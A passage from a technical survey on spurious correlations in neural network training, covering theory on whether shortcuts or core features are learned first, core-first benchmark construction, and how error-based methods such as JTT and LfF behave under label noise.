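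Degree is a less reliable guide for staircases, because a network learns a staircase one term at a time. According to two of the paper's lemmas, every term of a staircase is equally correlated with the staircase's value, and a shortcut term's correlation with the label is 2λ − 1 times its correlation with the shortcut's value. In the paper's example, the shortcut has degree 7 and the core feature has degree 14. At λ = 0.9, the label's correlation is 0.25 with the shortcut's first coordinate and 0.21 with the core feature's. At λ = 0.8, the shortcut's correlation drops to 0.19, so the core feature's first coordinate is more strongly correlated with the label even though the core feature has twice the degree.

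With signals this close, a network could start learning both staircases before it finishes either. Neither would then clearly be learned first, which is why staircases are used to test group inference when learning overlaps.

### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

The order matters because whatever the network learns first changes the gradient for everything else. If it has learned the shortcut completely and nothing about the core feature, the best it can do is assign probability λ to the label that the shortcut predicts.

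With cross-entropy loss, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. This is 1 − λ for a majority example and λ for a minority example. Majority examples make up a share λ of the data, so their total pull is λ(1 − λ), and the total pull of the minority is (1 − λ)λ, which is the same. The two groups now cancel along the shortcut, and the remaining gradient favours the core feature. Its strength is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ if there had been no spurious correlation, so the network learns the core feature at

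4λ(1 − λ)

times the normal speed. The factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues also counted how many epochs their networks took to reach a core correlation of 0.95. The number barely changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. They suggest this happens because the shortcut's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above some correlation strength, and because the shortcut is hard to unlearn by gradient descent when λ is high. Part of the effect may come from the shape of 4λ(1 − λ), which is nearly flat around ½ and falls quickly near 1. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, but they had an unlimited supply of new examples. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

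The same calculation applies to a network that has learned only the core feature and assigns probability p to the right label. Every example, majority or minority, then contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, so the shortcut's gradient is 2(1 − p) times its original size. This is a tenth at p = 0.95 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. A learned shortcut, by contrast, reduces the core feature's gradient to a fixed fraction of its original size.

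A shortcut can still do harm when the core feature has a small lead. In the experiments, a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature substantially slowed learning of the core feature. This fits the ratio of 0.8 at equal degree, since a shortcut that gets 80% of the core feature's initial push will probably be learned too.

### Conditions on the strength of the features

Fazla and Hashemi describe features by strength instead of degree. They prove that the shortcut leads if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where α is the correlation strength written λ above. Their proof also shows what happens when this condition does not hold.

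In the very wide networks they study, training on one example shifts the output on another by an amount that depends on a fixed measure of their similarity, the kernel. Fazla and Hashemi assume a "spiked" kernel, which has one part for each feature. Two examples are similar in the core part if they have the same label, and similar in the spurious part if their shortcuts suggest the same label. Adding up the shifts at the start of training gives the speed at which the output moves towards the right label:

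majority: [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] / 2,
minority: [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] / 2.

If the shortcut leads, the second speed is negative, and the network starts by getting minority examples wrong. The reverse condition is

β_c > β_s(2α − 1).

Both speeds are then positive, and the network moves towards the right label on every example from the first step.

However, minority examples can still lag far behind majority ones. If the two features are equally strong and α = 0.95, the core feature leads, but the output moves 19 times as fast on majority examples as on minority ones. The core feature would have to be 2.7 times as strong as the shortcut to reduce that ratio to two. Between these two cases, the core feature leads, but early losses are still a good indicator of an example's group. That range seems closer to overlapping than to core-first learning. A method that ranks examples by loss might still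 work there, but one that collects misclassified examples might find few.

The formula also assumes that the core feature always matches the training label. If it matches in only a fraction q of examples, β_c becomes β_c(2q − 1). The common version of Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, which halves β_c, so a shortcut of equal strength comes first if it agrees with more than 75% of the labels.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, which introduced SPARE, reaches almost the same condition from a different model. Each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and random noise, with the two vectors at right angles. A two-layer network trained on squared loss behaves almost like a linear model at first, and the contributions of the two features to its output grow in proportion to

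core: ‖v_c‖² × (size of the class) / n,
spurious: ‖v_s‖² × (examples of the class with this shortcut − examples of the other class with it) / n,

where n is now the number of training examples. With two classes of equal size, the core feature grows faster if ‖v_c‖² > (2α − 1)‖v_s‖². This is Fazla and Hashemi's reverse condition, with strength defined as squared length.

Noise matters somewhat later in training. SPARE's theory defines a feature's noise-to-signal ratio R as the standard deviation of the noise along it divided by its length. If minority groups are small enough, the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples is at most about

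√2 × R_s / R_c

once the initial linear model has converged. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is 0.14, which is small next to labels of ±1. The network then relies on the shortcut almost exclusively.

Reversing this condition does not prove that the network will rely on the core feature, because the bound is only an upper limit on that feature's contribution. If both features are equally noisy, the bound is 1.41, which allows the core feature to dominate but does not show that it does. If the core feature is much less noisy, the network will probably rely on it, because the two features look nearly alike in training data with a tiny minority.

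The two stages could also favour different features. A shortcut with a long vector but a lot of noise might lead in the linear stage and then lose to a core feature with a shorter vector and less noise.

### A network with a core-first condition

The core-first case gets explicit treatment from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*. Each of their inputs consists of patches, one containing the core feature with strength β_c, one containing the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest containing noise. Their model is a small convolutional network whose neurons cube their input. From bounds on how fast its weights align with each feature, they conclude that

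- the network learns the shortcut first if β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1),
- it learns the core feature first if β_c > β_s.

At α = 0.95, the two conditions do not determine which feature comes first if β_c is between 0.966β_s and β_s.

Cubing also changes how a small lead develops. The alignment x with a feature grows roughly as

x_{t+1} = x_t + ηA × x_t²,

where η is the learning rate and A is larger for stronger features. Because growth depends on x², whichever feature is ahead pulls away. Suppose A is 20% larger for the core feature and both start from the same small x. In a continuous version of the formula, by the time x for the core feature has shot up, x for the shortcut is only about six times its starting value. In the kernel model, a feature with a 20% higher initial speed starts out only 20% ahead. The same difference between two features could therefore lead to clearly separate phases in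 one network and overlapping ones in another.

Deng and colleagues checked their prediction on synthetic data in which the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of examples. When the shortcut was stronger than the core feature, ERM hardly learned the core feature and scored 0% in the worst group. When they made the core feature stronger and kept the agreement at 98%, ERM learned it. So severe group imbalance is not enough to make a network rely on the shortcut.

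This is good evidence that core-first learning can happen under ordinary training, though only in data generated from the theory's own model. The theorem assumes that the shortcut is much stronger than the core feature, so the core-first condition is extrapolated from the theorem's growth bounds, with support from the experiment. Deng and colleagues describe what a real core-first dataset would be like but do not name one.

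### A proof for the whole training run

The results above cover the start of training or simplify how it proceeds. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed ordinary stochastic gradient descent from random initial weights to the end of training, for their XOR label and one-coordinate shortcut. They divide training into three phases. In the table, d is the number of coordinates, η is the learning rate and θ is the size of the initial weights. The phase lengths omit constant factors.

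| Phase | Length in steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | In each neuron, the weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | Shortcut weights grow exponentially until predictions follow the shortcut |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the core feature hardly grows |

During phase I, the core feature also grows, and the shortcut does not yet suppress it. Both grow exponentially at comparable rates, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √d. The parity ratio above has the same form, since it equals (2λ − 1)√n when the core feature has degree 2 and the shortcut has degree 1.

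The suppression comes in phase II. The network is by then confident on majority examples, so they contribute little gradient, and LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that the minority's share of the data is much smaller than 1/log d. If it is a constant share instead, the shortcut weights overshoot and shrink again, and in simulations with 100 coordinates some neurons then learned the XOR. For a simplified single neuron, they calculate that the core feature grows at a rate of

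2π(1 − π) × log((1 − π)/π),

where π is the minority's share. The rate is about 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%. The factor 2π(1 − π) is the weakened gradient that Qiu and colleagues found, and here it determines how long the network takes to recover from the shortcut.

The proof also implies, as LaBonte and Muthukumar point out, that JTT must wait at least until phase I ends before collecting its error set. Until then, the network does not reliably follow the shortcut, so its mistakes may not correspond to the minority group. This lower bound grows extremely slowly with d, but it leaves out constants, so it doesn't give a number of epochs for Waterbirds.

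It also assumes that the shortcut comes first. Suppose the features swapped places, so that the label was a single coordinate and the shortcut was an XOR. With n = 100 and λ = 0.9, the parity ratio would be 0.08, which puts the core feature far ahead. The network would probably never follow the shortcut, so waiting would not help JTT. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not analyse this case, and a proof would need to show that the shortcut stays behind throughout training.

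### Why the theorems do not settle the order in real datasets

Each result buys its precision with assumptions that real datasets and networks do not meet:

| Model | Part of training | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Parities, gradient gap | First step | Separate coordinates for each feature, specially chosen initial weights |
| Parities, layer-wise training | A modified procedure | Core feature of much higher degree |
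| Spiked kernel | Initial stretch | Infinite width, a separate subnetwork for each feature, the same feature strengths in every example |
| SPARE's two-layer network | Early phases | Features at right angles, squared loss, a very small minority for the noise condition |
| Cubic convolutional network | Early phase | Features at right angles, each in its own patch |
| Linear shortcut and XOR | Whole run | New examples at every step, a minority share that shrinks as d grows |

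The most common assumption in these models is that core and spurious features are separable. In a photograph, however, a bird and its background share edges, colours and lighting, and the same early layers process both. Qiu and colleagues give the assumption some support, finding that trained networks used largely separate sets of neurons for core and spurious features. But those sets may not have been separate at the start of training.

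A more practical problem is that nobody can look up the values in the conditions. A photograph of a gull has no defined degree, and Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave feature strength without a strict definition. Researchers would have to estimate β_c and β_s by watching a network learn, and would then already know the order they wanted to predict. The conditions are more useful for predicting how the order changes. For example, if a network learns the shortcut slightly faster than the core feature at a correlation strength of 0.95, it should learn the core feature faster at some lower strength.

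The theorems also assume that training starts from random weights, while most networks trained on Waterbirds or CelebA are pretrained. Qiu and colleagues compared randomly initialized and pretrained networks on images that pair a photograph of a car or truck with a simpler picture as the shortcut. The pretrained networks were more robust to shortcuts of different complexities. Pretrained networks often contain an easily decodable core feature before fine-tuning begins, and the formulas don't account for this head start.

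The theorems above are about gradient descent or its stochastic version, SGD, but practitioners often use Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient, so two gradients that differ sixteenfold in size produce updates of the same size. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that, for clusters of points in two dimensions, gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one dimension, while a simplified form of Adam uses both dimensions.

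They also trained networks on Qiu and colleagues' staircases, with a core feature of degree 8, a shortcut of degree 1 and λ = 0.9. At comparable training loss, the decoded core correlation was 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with SGD, while the decoded spurious correlation was 0.36 with Adam and 0.78 with SGD. The choice of optimiser can therefore change how much of each feature a network has learned from the same data. These figures come from a single point in training, so they cannot show whether Adam reversed the order in which the features were learned or only let the core feature catch up sooner.

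## Datasets built so that the core feature is easier

Theory doesn't determine which feature a model learns first from photographs, but researchers can build datasets in which the core feature is clearly easier to learn. Benchmark designers usually make it harder. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the standard setup as one where the core feature predicts the training label perfectly, the spurious feature predicts it imperfectly, and the core feature is harder to learn. The simplest way to make the core feature easier is to keep the images and change which feature the labels refer to.

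### Swapping the task and the bias

The swap in *Learning from Failure* uses Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in which each kind of object usually appears with its own type of image damage, such as fog or blur. Corrupted CIFAR-10 comes in two versions with different lists of ten corruptions. Nam and colleagues trained one network to recognise the usual target and another to recognise the usual bias. For comparison, they trained networks on data in which the two features were uncorrelated. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data:

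| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | object | corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | corruption | object | 98.34% | 99.62% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | object | corruption | 21.07% | 79.65% |
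| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | corruption | object | 98.64% | 99.80% |

The correlation strength was apparently 99%, since the paper's results for that strength include the same accuracies for the digit task and the first object task. The strength was the same in both directions, so predictivity cannot explain why the correlation did a lot of harm in one direction and little in the other. The two directions differed in which feature was easier to learn.

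Accuracy on the reversed Corrupted CIFAR-10 tasks still fell by about 1%. In the first version, the error rate more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to 1.66%. Perhaps the network used the object to decide between corruptions that look alike. Nam and colleagues still count these biases as benign, so in practice whether a bias is benign is a matter of degree.

They also plotted the training loss separately for majority and minority examples. Under malignant bias, the majority's loss quickly fell towards zero. The minority's loss first rose, and began to fall only once the majority's was near zero. The initial rise is expected if the network follows the shortcut, because it then becomes more confident in the wrong answer on every minority example. Under benign bias, the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

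A network could follow the shortcut early, unlearn it and still finish with high accuracy, but the loss curves would then show its minority loss rising above its majority loss during training. The reversed tasks are therefore good evidence of core-first learning, though a very brief reliance on the shortcut might not be visible in the curves.

Swapping the labels also keeps the same minority examples, because an image whose colour is not the usual one for its digit is in the minority whichever of the two is the label. At a correlation strength of 99%, Colored MNIST has about 600 such images among its 60,000 training images. One could use JTT or LfF to look for them in the reversed task, but Nam and colleagues ran LfF on these datasets only with the digit or the object as the target.

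### Two images in one

Murali and colleagues designed Dominoes, in which each feature has its own half of the image, whereas in Colored MNIST both features occupy the same pixels. The bottom half is the core feature and the top half is the shortcut. Each half comes from one of two classes, such as 0 or 1 from MNIST, coat or dress from Fashion MNIST, or aeroplane or car from CIFAR-10. Another source is KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They also made an easier version of KMNIST by adding a small white patch to the corner of every image in one class.

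They ordered the sources by mean prediction depth, the average number of layers a network needs to settle on a classification:

patched KMNIST (1.1) < MNIST (2.2) < Fashion MNIST (3.9) < KMNIST (5.0) < SVHN (5.9) < CIFAR-10 (6.8).

SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, does not appear in the pairs below. For each pair, a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was trained and then tested on images with the top half blacked out. A network that relies on the core feature should still classify these images correctly, while one that relies on the shortcut should fall to about 50% accuracy.

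| Core feature | Shortcut | Shortcut's depth minus core's | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | +2.9 | 98.95% |
| Fashion MNIST | MNIST | −1.7 | 50.75% |
| KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | 98.30% |
| KMNIST | MNIST | −2.8 | 50.48% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | +4.6 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | patched KMNIST | −1.1 | 68.78% |

Every network scored at least 98.9% on held-out images when both halves were visible, so accuracy on an ordinary validation set would not have shown which feature each network used.

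Accuracy varies much more between runs for the last pair than for the others, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over four runs compared with 3 or less. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in depth, which lets the random initialisation determine which feature the network uses. In these experiments, a difference of 1.7 layers was enough for the network to use the same feature consistently and 1.1 was not, but six pairs are too few to establish a threshold.

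Another limitation is that the depths seem to come from VGG16 networks trained on each dataset separately, while the Dominoes networks are ResNet-18s trained on two classes from each. Difficulty depends on the model, so the ordering by depth is only a proxy for what is easy for a ResNet-18 to learn. It predicted the outcome correctly where the difference in depth was large.

In the Dominoes training data, the two halves of each image always agree. Both features predict the label perfectly and differ only in difficulty, so Dominoes can test the effect of difficulty alone. But the training data also has no minority examples. Any error set would contain only majority examples that are hard for some other reason, so this version cannot test JTT or LfF.

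The table shows which feature each network used at the end of training, but not when the network learned that feature. However, no training image contradicts the shortcut, so training would not make a network abandon a shortcut it had already learned. A network that ends up relying on the core feature therefore probably learned that feature first.

Blacking out half of an image can also give misleading results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may still respond to the blank half, since it looks more like a 1 than a 0. This makes the results near 50% harder to interpret, because the network may have learned more about the core feature than its score suggests. It does not undermine the results near 99%, because the blank half contains no information about the class.

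Kirichenko and colleagues also built versions of Dominoes with correlation strengths of 95% and 99%, which contain minority examples. They used MNIST digits as the shortcut and a harder image as the core feature, so the core feature is not the easier one to learn. *HSFM* (2026) uses a similar dataset in which 3,592 of the training cars appear with the usual digit and 398 with the other one. Relabelling either dataset by its digits would make the digit the core feature and the photograph the shortcut. The core feature would then be easier than the shortcut, as in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 pair above, and the dataset would still contain minority examples. Neither paper tries this.

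### Newer experiments with digits

Two papers from 2026 study cases where a network relies more on the digit than on a spurious cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) uses a single bright pixel as the cue, and the pixel's position depends on the digit's class. A convolutional network trained by SGD relied only on the digit for much of the training run, although a person would probably call the pixel the simpler feature.

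To measure this, Dragutinović and colleagues repeatedly tested the network on plain digits and on images where the pixel indicated a different class from the digit. Unlike the swap and Murali's Dominoes, these tests track the use of both features over time. SGD lost its advantage as the pixel became brighter, which they attribute to the pixel becoming the dominant feature. Designers can therefore adjust the pixel's brightness to change whether the core feature or the shortcut is learned first, without changing how well either feature predicts the label.

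The optimiser also mattered. Muon is a recent optimiser that evens out each update to a layer's weights, so that the weights change about as much in directions with weak gradients as in those with strong ones. When trained with Muon on the same images, the network began using the pixel earlier and ended up favouring it over the digit.

A simplified model shows why this happens. In a two-layer linear network, let s be the strength of a feature, σ(t) how much of it the network has learned by time t, and σ₀ the small amount present at the start. Then

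gradient descent: σ(t) = s / [1 + (s/σ₀ − 1) × e^(−2st)],
simplified Muon: σ(t) = min(t², s).

Suppose the core feature has strength 2, the shortcut has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. When gradient descent has learned half of the core feature, it has learned about 4% of the shortcut. When simplified Muon has learned half of the core feature, it has already learned the whole shortcut. Whether a dataset's core feature is learned first can therefore depend on the optimiser. The pixel always agrees with the label in the training data, so this dataset has no minority examples either.

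In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, and varied the size of the training set. In one scenario the images also carried a small watermark, drawn from a large bank of random patterns. A network could use the watermark to predict the label better than from the digit alone, but only after memorising the patterns.

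Their theory treats a network as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost,

cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that remain because the rule predicts imperfectly. Setting the costs of the two rules equal gives the size at which the network should switch from the core feature to the rule that exploits the watermark:

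N = (L_watermark − L_core) / (D_core − D_watermark).

If the watermark rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, the switch should come at 40,000 examples. As predicted, the networks relied on the digit at intermediate training set sizes and abandoned it at larger ones. Across all settings tested, including ones where colour was an easy shortcut, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

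These switches happen between networks trained on different amounts of data, so they do not show the order of learning within one training run. They do show a risk for core-first datasets, because a network can still rely on a harder shortcut if it predicts the label better than the easy core feature. If the core feature always gives the right label, D_core is zero, the watermark cannot reduce it further, and the formula predicts no switch.

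### Which pairs are suitable for a swap

Swapping the core feature and the shortcut is most likely to work when one is much easier to learn than the other. Scimeca and colleagues estimated the difficulty of four cues in simple drawings by finding the smallest network of a given type that could memorise each one. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks tended to rely more on the cues that were easier by this measure. Colour as the core feature and shape as the shortcut would therefore be a promising pair, as would scale and orientation. No cue dominated in photographs of faces, so swapping ethnicity and age, for example, might give a less clear result.

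Swapping the target and the shortcut does not always make the bias benign, as Waterbirds shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on an inverted version, with the background as the target and the bird as the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at a correlation strength of 95%, compared with 93.2% on balanced training data. In the usual direction, the figures were 73.8% and 91.9%, so the bias was malignant both ways.

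In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the shortcut leads if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. This condition cannot hold in both directions, because each feature would have to be stronger than the other, but it can fail in both. At α = 0.95, it fails in both when neither feature is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the other. Whichever feature is core then leads only narrowly, so minority examples still lag. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained, so the model fits them only loosely. Even so, harm in both directions suggests that the bird and the background are close in difficulty, and inverted Waterbirds may well produce overlapping learning instead of core-first learning.

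### How to build a core-first benchmark

None of the experiments above combines an easy core feature, minority examples and a direct measurement of the order in which the model learns the features. The following procedure combines all three, starting from an ordinary benchmark.

1. Choose a dataset with labels for both features and strong evidence that the usual shortcut is far easier to learn. Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 meet this condition better than Waterbirds.

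2. Keep the images and use the old shortcut as the new label. A green 3 in Colored MNIST now has the label "green", and its shape is the shortcut. Do not add label noise, which could give the shortcut an advantage.

3. Check the correlation strength within each class. If the classes are equal in size and each has its own shortcut value, as in Colored MNIST, the swap leaves it unchanged. In Waterbirds, the usual strength is 95% for both kinds of bird. After a swap, landbirds make up 98.4% of the images with a land background, while waterbirds make up only 85.2% of those with a water background. Resampling the images can correct this.

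4. Keep the correlation strength below 100%. With 60,000 training images, a strength of 95% leaves 3,000 minority examples and a strength of 99% leaves 600.

5. Make the core feature hard enough that the first network makes some mistakes. Networks recognise the colours in swapped Colored MNIST almost perfectly, so the error set would soon be nearly empty. Adding variation to the colours should help, but it may take a lot. Nam and colleagues tried four levels of colour variation with the digit as the target, and accuracy on balanced data stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%, so colour probably remained much easier than shape at all four. Milder damage in Corrupted CIFAR-10 has two effects, as it makes the corruption harder to recognise and the object easier. Too mild a setting could make the two features overlap.

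6. Measure the order of learning with the first network that the group-inference method will use, including its optimiser and any pretraining. At short intervals, compute its core and spurious correlations on balanced images, and check that the core correlation rises first. Repeat this with several random seeds, since the noisy Dominoes pair shows how much a single run can mislead.

7. Run the same method on the original labels as a control. The images and the minority examples are identical, so differences in image quality or minority size cannot explain a change in the method's performance. The swapped task is also easier overall, however, so compare the minority's enrichment in the two error sets as well as the final accuracy.

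## What error-based methods do when the core feature is learned first

JTT and LfF use a first network's mistakes or losses, so simple arithmetic can largely predict what they would do on a core-first dataset. Direct tests are rare, so much of the argument below rests on calculations, and published experiments support parts of it.

### From error rates to training weight

Let π be the minority's share of the training data, and let e_min and e_maj be the first network's error rates on minority and majority examples. The minority's share of the error set is

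π e_min / [ π e_min + (1 − π) e_maj ].

Because JTT counts each mistake λ_up times, a group with error rate e has an average weight of 1 + (λ_up − 1)e, and the minority's share of the total training weight is

π[1 + (λ_up − 1)e_min] / { π[1 + (λ_up − 1)e_min] + (1 − π)[1 + (λ_up − 1)e_maj] }.

The next table applies both formulas to invented error rates, with a 5% minority and λ_up = 50.

| Order | Minority error rate | Majority error rate | Minority share of error set | Minority share of training weight |
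|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-first | 98% | 2% | 72% | 57% |
| Overlapping | 30% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Core-first | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

A larger λ_up would not balance the groups in the overlapping case. As λ_up grows, the minority's share of the total weight approaches its share of the error set, which is 14%, but cannot exceed it. With a 5% minority, JTT can weight the two groups equally only if the first network's error rate is more than 19 times as high on the minority as on the majority. The shortcut-first error rates meet that condition, and a λ_up of 31 would balance the groups exactly.

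The assumption of equal error rates is an idealisation. Even when a model learns the core feature first, it can learn minority examples somewhat more slowly, so a real error set might contain slightly more than 5% minority examples. That would still be far below the 50% that balancing requires.

The shortcut-first row matches a worked example in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. In that example, the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, the first network departs from the shortcut 2% of the time, and the paper's enrichment theorem gives a minority share of about 72%. The theorem assumes that the network's predictions match the shortcut with probability 1 − ε overall, but its proof uses that probability within the majority and the minority separately, which is a stronger assumption.

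Suppose a two-class network learns the core feature first, ignores the shortcut, and misclassifies 10% of each group. Its predictions match the shortcut on 90% of majority examples and 10% of minority examples, or 86% overall. Using the 14% disagreement as ε, the theorem's formula gives a minority share of 24%, but the true share is 5%. Even a perfect bird classifier would agree with the background on 95% of the Waterbirds training data, so high agreement with the shortcut on training data is poor evidence that a network uses it. Testing for shortcut use requires measuring agreement on minority examples or on balanced data.

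### Which examples gain weight

In the core-first row, the misclassified tenth of the data receives 85% of the total weight. If 2% of all examples are mislabeled and the first network misclassifies all of them, their share of the weight rises from 2% to 17%.

LfF produces a similar result more gradually through its weight W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D), which compares the losses of the biased network f_B and the debiased network f_D. Suppose f_B has learned to recognise birds. Some plausible probabilities for the training label, again invented, give these weights:

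| Example | Probability from f_B | Probability from f_D | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, usual background | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Clear bird, unusual background | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Half-hidden bird, either background | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mislabelled bird, either background | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The background makes no difference to the weight, while a half-hidden bird counts about eight times as much as a clear one.

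LfF's loss for f_B also keeps the weights on mislabelled examples high. If f_B gives the wrong label a probability of p = 0.02, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reduces the example's gradient to 6% of its value under ordinary cross-entropy, so f_B hardly learns the label and its loss stays high. If f_D then memorises that label and reaches p = 0.9, W rises to 0.97. The example therefore keeps a high weight, although its gradient still shrinks as f_D fits it.

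Researchers also use generalised cross-entropy on its own to defend against label noise, because it gives less weight to examples with high losses. On a core-first dataset, f_B could easily be the better of the two classifiers.

### When the core feature always matches the label

If every training label is correct and the core feature is readable in every image, the core feature predicts every label correctly under any reweighting, however often JTT copies some examples. The error set has the same mix of majority and minority examples as the rest of the data, so upweighting it carries no information about groups and leaves the shortcut's predictivity unchanged. A network that would have learned the core feature under ERM should therefore still learn it.

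The most likely drawback is added statistical noise. When a tenth of the examples count 50 times each, a weighted average over the dataset is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 14% of it, by the usual formula for effective sample size. The final network might therefore overfit the copied examples. But the extra weight on half-hidden birds could also help it recognise such birds, so overall accuracy could rise or fall.

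How much the weights matter also depends on how long the final network trains. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reviews earlier findings that reweighting has little effect on the solution once a network fits all its training data. Reweighting has more effect with strong regularisation or early stopping.

The same paper ran JTT and LfF on two datasets with no explicit shortcut groups, one of satellite images to classify by land use and one of tissue slides from different hospitals. On the satellite images, average accuracy was 53.3% for ERM, 52.1% for JTT and 49.6% for LfF. On the tissue slides, it was 70.6%, 66.3% and 65.8%. Nobody measured the order of learning on either dataset, so these results don't test what happens when the core feature is learned first. They suggest that upweighting hard examples lowers accuracy by a few points when the examples a model gets wrong don't correspond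 to a group that matters at test time.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* includes a milder example, in which models separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after training on data with 95% of the 8s removed. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% and JTT reached 92.2%. The gap is small and the ERM figure comes from an earlier paper, so it may mean little. The paper's own error-based method sent 71.4% of the 8s to its "hard" branch, so they were still harder than other digits. The mistakes evidently contained some group information, but ERM already did well enough that using it could add little.

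### When some labels are wrong

Wrong labels can make an error set harmful rather than just useless. For example, in a two-class version of Colored MNIST where 5% of the labels are wrong, shape predicts the given label 95% of the time and colour 85% of the time, so shape is the more predictive feature. Suppose the first network has learned only shape.

Out of every 1,000 training images, the network misclassifies the 50 with wrong labels. JTT with λ_up = 19 repeats each of these 19 times, giving 950 copies to go with the 950 correctly labelled images. Shape now predicts the label for half of the new training set, which is no better than chance. Colour still predicts it 85% of the time, because the standard construction assigns colours according to the given label, even when that label is wrong, so the best rule for the new training set is to follow colour and ignore shape.

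A much smaller factor is enough to change which feature is the better predictor. Shape's predictivity after upweighting is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 λ_up),

which falls below 85% once λ_up exceeds about 3.4. In this setup the two features are independent given the label, so the best rule follows whichever is more predictive when they disagree. Ideal training on the original data would therefore produce a shape classifier, while ideal training on JTT's version would produce a colour classifier.

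Minority images make up 15% of the error set in this calculation, the same as in the full training set, so its enrichment is exactly 1. An uninformative error set can thus do real damage that measuring enrichment alone would not reveal.

The result depends on how the wrong labels arose. If the colours followed the true digit instead, colour would disagree with most of the wrong labels, and upweighting by 19 would reduce colour's predictivity to 50% as well. Waterbirds probably resembles the harmful version, because its designers chose each background according to the bird's label, so a bird that was already mislabelled would usually have the background that matches its wrong label.

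Experiments with added label noise show that mislabelled examples can dominate an error set. In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) flipped a random share of the Waterbirds labels and trained several methods on the noisy data.

| Flipped labels | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | JTT, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% | 86.5% |
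| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% |

An average accuracy of 10.7% on a two-class task is far worse than guessing, so the final network had apparently learned to give the opposite of the right answer. Upweighting the error set could explain this. If that set contains all the examples with flipped labels and few others, then at 20% noise the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones once the upweighting factor λ_up exceeds 4.

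The labels were flipped after the birds and backgrounds had been combined, so the backgrounds of mislabeled images mostly contradicted their labels. In that case, the calculation predicts inverted answers rather than a shift to the shortcut, which matches the table. Networks also tend to rely on the background early in training on Waterbirds, so the experiment doesn't test core-first learning, though it is good evidence that label noise can dominate an error set.

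LfF's response to noise was less predictable. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only fell from 71.0% to 66.0% at 30% noise. On CelebA it fell from 78.8% to 8.0% at 10% noise, while ERM stayed close to 48%. According to *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), JTT also performed poorly on the text dataset MultiNLI, even at a low noise rate, because it could not separate minority examples from mislabelled ones.

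*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* comes closer to showing that an error-based method can push a model towards the shortcut. On its synthetic data, JTT mainly upweighted mislabelled points, and the final model memorised them using irrelevant noise coordinates. The minority points received little extra weight, so the model memorised those too and learned to rely on the spurious feature.

Correctly labelled images may also lead the network to rely on the spurious cue. If a bird is too blurred to identify, the network can't infer the label from the bird, but the background still matches the label 95% of the time. Training on an error set full of such images would encourage the network to use the background, much as training on the mislabelled digits encourages it to use colour. The strength of this effect depends on how many of the hard images are impossible to identify, and a network trained for longer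 might learn to classify some of them.

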